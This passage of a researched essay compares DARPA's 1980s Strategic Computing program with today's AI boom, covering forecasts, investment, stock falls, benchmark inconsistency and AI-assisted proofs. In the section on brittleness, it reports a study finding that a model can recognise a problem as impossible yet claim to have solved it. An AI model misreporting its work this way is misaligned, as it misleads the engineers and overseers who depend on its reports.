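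The driving goal was late by at least 12 years, and the full mission by more. The planned method was wrong. The Stanford team relied on laser sensors, statistical estimates and machine learning, with nothing like the 6,500-rule expert system in the 1983 plan. *ARPA and SCI* treats SC's vehicles as direct ancestors of the Grand Challenge, so the money may have helped. It also says that the hardware eventually far exceeded what the planners had asked for, but that there was nothing useful to do with an expert system on it. "Late, not wrong" is therefore a fair description of some of SC's goals, but not of its main technique.

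Schwartz's pessimism was more accurate than Kahn's optimism, but not on everything. He was right about general-purpose expert systems. When Hayes-Roth of Teknowledge revised an encyclopedia article on them for 1992, he made no predictions about their speed. Schwartz was also right that driving needed new ideas, but he saw no new ideas at Carnegie Mellon, whose statistical approach to speech recognition lasted for decades. Parallel computing, which he chose to back, was a real trend, but its machines were very hard to program, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Schwartz was judging what deserved money at the time and gave no dates, so nobody can score him as strictly as the planners.

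### How other forecasts have fared

SC is a single case, and people retell it because it disappointed. A wider set of forecasts includes errors in both directions.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: a computer becomes chess champion | By 1968 | 1997 |
| Monty Newborn, 1979: master-level chess | By 1984 | 1983 |
| Newborn, 1979: grandmaster-level chess | By 1988 | A program beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988 |
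| Newborn, 1979: better than any human at chess | By 1992 | A computer beat the world champion in 1997 |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis in several cities | 2019 | Paid rides in San Francisco from 2022 |
| Forecasters, 2021: best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 12.7% by June 2022 | About 50% |

Newborn, a computer scientist, predicted well by the standards of a field famous for bad predictions. David Levy, the chess master who had won a ten-year bet against two AI researchers in 1978, was more cautious. In a book excerpted in Computers and People, he guessed that programs would reach strong grandmaster level between 1995 and 2000, which proved too late. Chess is a favorable case for forecasting because players have numerical ratings, programs had been improving steadily, and a program can play without machine vision.

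The largest collection of AI promises shows a much worse record. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "We studied 914 AI companies and understood bubbles anew", covers 239 public predictions and promises with target years, the earliest from 1958. In its count, 13 had come true on time, 5 late and 17 in part, and 89 had not come true. The 13 are about 10 percent of these four groups combined. For the 89, the median time elapsed was already 3.7 times the period promised.

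These four groups add up to only 124. The 10 percent is therefore a share of the promises that the analysts scored, and many of the other 115 may not have come due. The analysts describe how they chose companies but not how they chose promises, and famous broken promises are easier to find than modest ones that were kept. Elon Musk made 78 of the promises, and 95 concern self-driving, so the sample is also lopsided. Huxiu's rule of thumb, that three promised years mean ten or more real ones, may be reasonable for driverless cars, but it is not a general law of AI. The analysts also describe optimistic schedules as a way to raise money before the technology is ready, an idea Cooper would have recognized.

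People who forecast test scores, with nothing to sell, have recently made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many forecasters in 2021 thought a score above 20 percent on MATH extremely unlikely by the following June. They underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more. These results cover a few benchmarks from a period of unusually fast progress, so they do not show that forecasts are now generally too slow. They do make it risky to add ten years to every AI prediction on the basis of SC's history.

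Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to score because their dates have not arrived, but they are unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in a large survey of experts moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. The new date was still roughly two decades away, as such predictions have tended to be. Such a large shift in one year suggests that the experts had little to base their estimates on.

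Kahn's experts assumed adequate funding, but DARPA published only one set of dates. One improvement on this 1983 method is to state what a date depends on and work out how it changes if that condition fails. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts with the measured trend that, from 2019 to 2025, the length of software task AI agents could complete half the time doubled about every seven months. It then assumes that further progress depends on the supply of computing power. In one illustrative slowdown, agents that can do a month-long task arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

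## Comparisons with AI investment and capability claims today

Most writers looking for a precedent for today's AI boom cite past AI winters in general, the dot-com bubble or the railroads. A few cite SC specifically, and they draw different lessons from it.

### Three writers who name the program

Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, warned the Pentagon not to repeat SC's mistakes and urged it not to promise too much on grand AI projects. The article appeared in War on the Rocks, a national security website, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She accepted that SC's work on speech and language had reached military and commercial users, but thought this was a small return on more than $1 billion.

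The advice is reasonable, but an agency that follows it may lose funding to one that doesn't. Salisbury herself points out that SC had to compete with Reagan's missile defense program, and Cooper never approved Robert Kahn's vaguer first proposal.

Jeremy Kahn (2025), in *Is an 'AI winter' coming?*, says SC and Schwartz's cuts contributed to the second winter but blames most of it on business frustration, which fits the record. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, hears similar promises today. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build human-level AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said it could arrive in 2026. These promises are harder to check than DARPA's promise of a vehicle that could drive 50 kilometers across country, because there is no agreed test for human-level AI.

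Some of the evidence from that autumn quickly became dated. Jeremy Kahn cited an MIT study which concluded that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots were failing, and a month later Fortune (2025) described business projects stuck in "pilot purgatory". Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Customers are clearly paying for AI, but that does not prove they are profiting from it.

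Senator compares the two booms from inside the research community. In 1982, nine papers at the main American AI conference had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles. The 2025 conference had 264 papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in their titles, up from two in 2023. The conference is now much larger, so the counts exaggerate the difference in enthusiasm. Investment also grew, with companies investing more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, over 80 times the 1985 figure after adjusting for inflation.

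Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, as with expert systems; in "realism", when it deflates slowly and the technology becomes an ordinary tool; or in "explosion", when the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet eventually did. He considers realism by far the most likely ending for the current boom, and admits he also hopes for it.

### Japan then, China now

Cooper used Japan's Fifth Generation project to win over Congress, though it didn't worry him much. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes something similar in American talk about China. It traces the fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a national plan for AI, and argues that this fear may rest on misconceptions about China's aims. Some people who voice it are sincere, but others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns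 on their investments.

An essay in the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Hamiltonian Journal* is more positive about rivalry. It lists the alarm over Japanese chip makers in the mid-1980s alongside the Second World War and Sputnik as crises that led the US government and industry to form major partnerships.

The two pieces are less opposed than they seem, because the United States faced two different Japanese challenges in the 1980s. Japanese companies had captured a dominant share of chip manufacturing, but Cooper and Robert Kahn found that Japan's Fifth Generation project was far behind. An official can therefore cite the decade to show that foreign competition is real or that lobbyists exaggerate it, and deciding which applies now requires evidence about China.

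Adrian Cox, a strategist at Deutsche Bank's research institute, reviewed AI's first 70 years in August 2026. According to 张雅琦's Chinese summary, *人工智能70年* ("70 Years of Artificial Intelligence"), Cox found that China passed the United States in total research and development spending in 2024. He attributes the apparently sudden success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to years of earlier investment. China is therefore a much stronger competitor than Japan's Fifth Generation project was, but that does not prove that its government is racing toward the same goal as American companies.

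### Who is paying, and how much

US consumer prices have nearly tripled since 1988, SC's peak year, so the program's $1 billion would be a little under $3 billion today. Anthropic takes in that much in about two weeks at its third-quarter rate.

The table gives the whole industry's spending as a share of the US economy because the total is harder to picture. The AI figure comes from the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh, who expects investment in data centers and related infrastructure to total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. Tooze (2026), in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, reproduces a Wall Street Journal report of his estimate. The figures for earlier build-outs come from Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. The SC figure is the program's $132 million divided by the size of the US economy, about $5.2 trillion.

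| Investment | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| SC, 1988 | 0.0025% |
| Electrification, at its peak | 0.5% |
| Internet and telecommunications, at their peak | 1.1% |
| Railroads, at their peak | 2.2% |
| AI build-out, projected yearly average for 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The last row is a projection, and lenders have already become more cautious. Parekh reports that companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September.

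These sums come mostly from private investors, lenders and customers. Nobody has the power over them that Schwartz had over DARPA's AI budget. But investors read the same news and can lose confidence together, so having thousands of them gives less protection than it would if each decided independently.

Wide use is another difference, but it does not guarantee that the boom will last. ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users by September 2025, according to Jeremy Kahn, and no AI product of the 1980s reached the general public on a similar scale. But at the height of the expert systems boom, nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 said they had deployed the systems, and many later gave them up.

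Today's AI investment most resembles SC in that spending is running ahead of returns. According to Cox's figures, fewer than half of American workers use AI in their jobs. On average, workers spend about 6 percent of their time on tasks that involve AI and save about 2 percent of their working hours. He expects the costs of a new technology to arrive before its benefits, because reorganizing a company takes years. His colleague Jim Reid told Fortune (2026) in July that measurable productivity gains were probably years away.

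Anthropic's finances depend heavily on growth. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Revenue grew 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, down from 144 percent the quarter before. If it grew 47 percent a quarter for another year, the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue at the new rate.

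SC never carried this risk. Congress funded it a year at a time, so DARPA could spend less when the results disappointed. Anthropic, by contrast, has to find customers for computing it has already agreed to buy. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) distinguishes in its title between difficulty recouping investment and a lack of demand. Dario Perkins, an economist whom Tooze quotes in *Cracks in the AI boom* (2026), likewise grants that revenue and demand are rising fast.

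William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a large physical build-out. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) see two traits of past busts in AI: investors can buy shares in companies that work only on AI, and outside money, much of it borrowed, is paying for construction.

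Warren and Gildea also see an important difference from past busts, in which builders expanded ahead of demand from paying customers. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. To cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow 64 percent a year, to about 2.7 times its present level. Anthropic has recently grown faster than that, but the whole industry would have to grow at that rate.

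Cheaper AI could either reduce or increase demand for data centers. Jeremy Kahn suggests that small AI models may leave the largest data centers idle, much as cheap workstations displaced Lisp machines. The cost of computing on graphics chips has fallen by more than 99 percent since 2006, but Cox argues that lower prices create enough new uses to raise total demand. The Lisp comparison also has a technical weakness, since a data center can run small models as well as large ones. Its owners would lose business if people ran those models on their phones instead.

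### Share prices, research money and capability

Weidensteiner and Balz (2026) judged in a July Commerzbank analysis, *The AI boom and its risks*, that the boom would probably continue for the time being. Chip stocks had already peaked in June. *Dead Load* (Rastogi 2026) reports that the main index of US chip stocks fell 12.25 percent on November 5, its worst day since March 2020, leaving it more than a third below that peak.

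Anthropic nevertheless sold shares to the public on November 19, in the largest such offering in history. According to Global Rift, it raised $81.3 billion and ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion. The next day its shares fell 9.1 percent, though they stayed above the offering price, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 3.7 percent. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, attribute the selling partly to doubts about heavy spending. They also mention election victories by candidates who wanted to slow data center construction, and a scandal that had brought down Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia.

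Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, compares the falls in share prices with those of 2000. Intel had fallen 64 percent from its high, compared with 60 percent in 2000, and Nvidia 48 percent, compared with 62 percent. Mackintosh chose big technology companies that survived the dot-com crash, so the comparison leaves out the companies that failed then and the AI companies founded since. He also notes that a recession followed the first crash, but none had yet followed the second.

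None of this amounts to an AI winter yet. Falling share prices, cuts in research funding and stalls in capability can lead to one another, but they happened somewhat separately in the 1980s. The Lisp machine market collapsed just before SC's best-funded year, and speech recognition kept improving while computer vision stalled.

AI investment and capability diverged even more clearly on November 20, 2026. Anthropic's shares fell 9.1 percent that day, and Levent Alpöge, one of its mathematicians, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

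A market slump would most likely slow AI progress by limiting computing power. If companies cannot borrow, they build fewer data centers, and their researchers have less computing power to train and test new models. That takes time, so it would be too early to see the effects of November's market falls.

Academic research depends more on governments than on share prices. Nextgov's *The AI bubble in Defense* (2025) suggests that if companies retreated, defense agencies could take over basic AI research, which they supported in the field's early decades. They may, but the second winter is a discouraging precedent because DARPA cut its AI budget just as the commercial market was failing.

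### Brittle then, inconsistent now

Expert systems were brittle, and work on one AI problem in the 1980s carried over poorly to the next. Salisbury writes that Saul Amarel, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1985, came to doubt the goal of general-purpose AI for this reason. Researchers could not, for example, adapt a vision system built for driving to work well in manufacturing.

Today's models are far more general, but a single test score can hide how unreliable they are. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, adapted from questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

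Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. Vision was also SC's great failure, but the resemblance is slight because the best models in this test got nearly every question right, at least on a first try.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tested 12 models three times each on 226 questions about four decades of satellite images. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 193 questions right all three times, 20 wrong all three times, and 13 right only some of the time. Four of the six leading models had more questions they got wrong every time than questions they got right only some of the time. Asking again can help when a model's answers vary, but not when it always gets the question wrong, which is closer to the old brittleness.

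Inconsistency also makes it hard to choose between models. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one kind in every run. GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three of its runs, even though their first-run scores were too close to tell the models apart reliably. The same researchers found that a model can notice that a problem is impossible and still report that it has solved it. An engineer who trusts that claim would be worse off than one whose expert system broke down.

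An AI's inconsistency matters much less in mathematics. Alpöge's proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes a Lean proof that OpenAI had released a month earlier of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. An AI can make a thousand failed attempts at a proof and lose only computing time, because the checker rejects them all, whereas the Pilot's Associate would have had to be right when the pilot asked.

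Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The comparison with Strategic Computing fails if today's models are judged at their best, since nothing in the 1983 plan approached a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But it still has some force if they are judged at their worst, especially for the kind of work DARPA had in mind, where nobody has time to check the answer.

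### Should anyone be looking for precedents?

The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks searching for precedents is a mistake. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people who are uncertain about the present turn to history and find a story with a reassuring end. The nuclear arms race, for instance, is a comforting comparison because governments managed it. He warns that such comparisons may lead us to underestimate how new the situation is.

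He mainly criticizes the comparison with the Manhattan Project. He thinks the difference is political economy, because "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" now drive the technology. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

No shareholders lost money when DARPA closed SC's accounts in 1993. DARPA had set out to build thinking machines and got a good speech recognizer. That outcome can reassure people who fear powerful AI only if they assume that today's systems will stall as SC's did, and the mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence that they had not stalled by then.

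Tooze's argument is weaker against narrower comparisons such as Gildea's, which concerns only what tends to happen when investors pay for a large build-out. Gildea's record of busts is not at all reassuring for shareholders. Tooze also draws on the past himself, describing the present as *Dr. Strangelove* combined with *The Big Short*, a film about the 2008 financial crisis.
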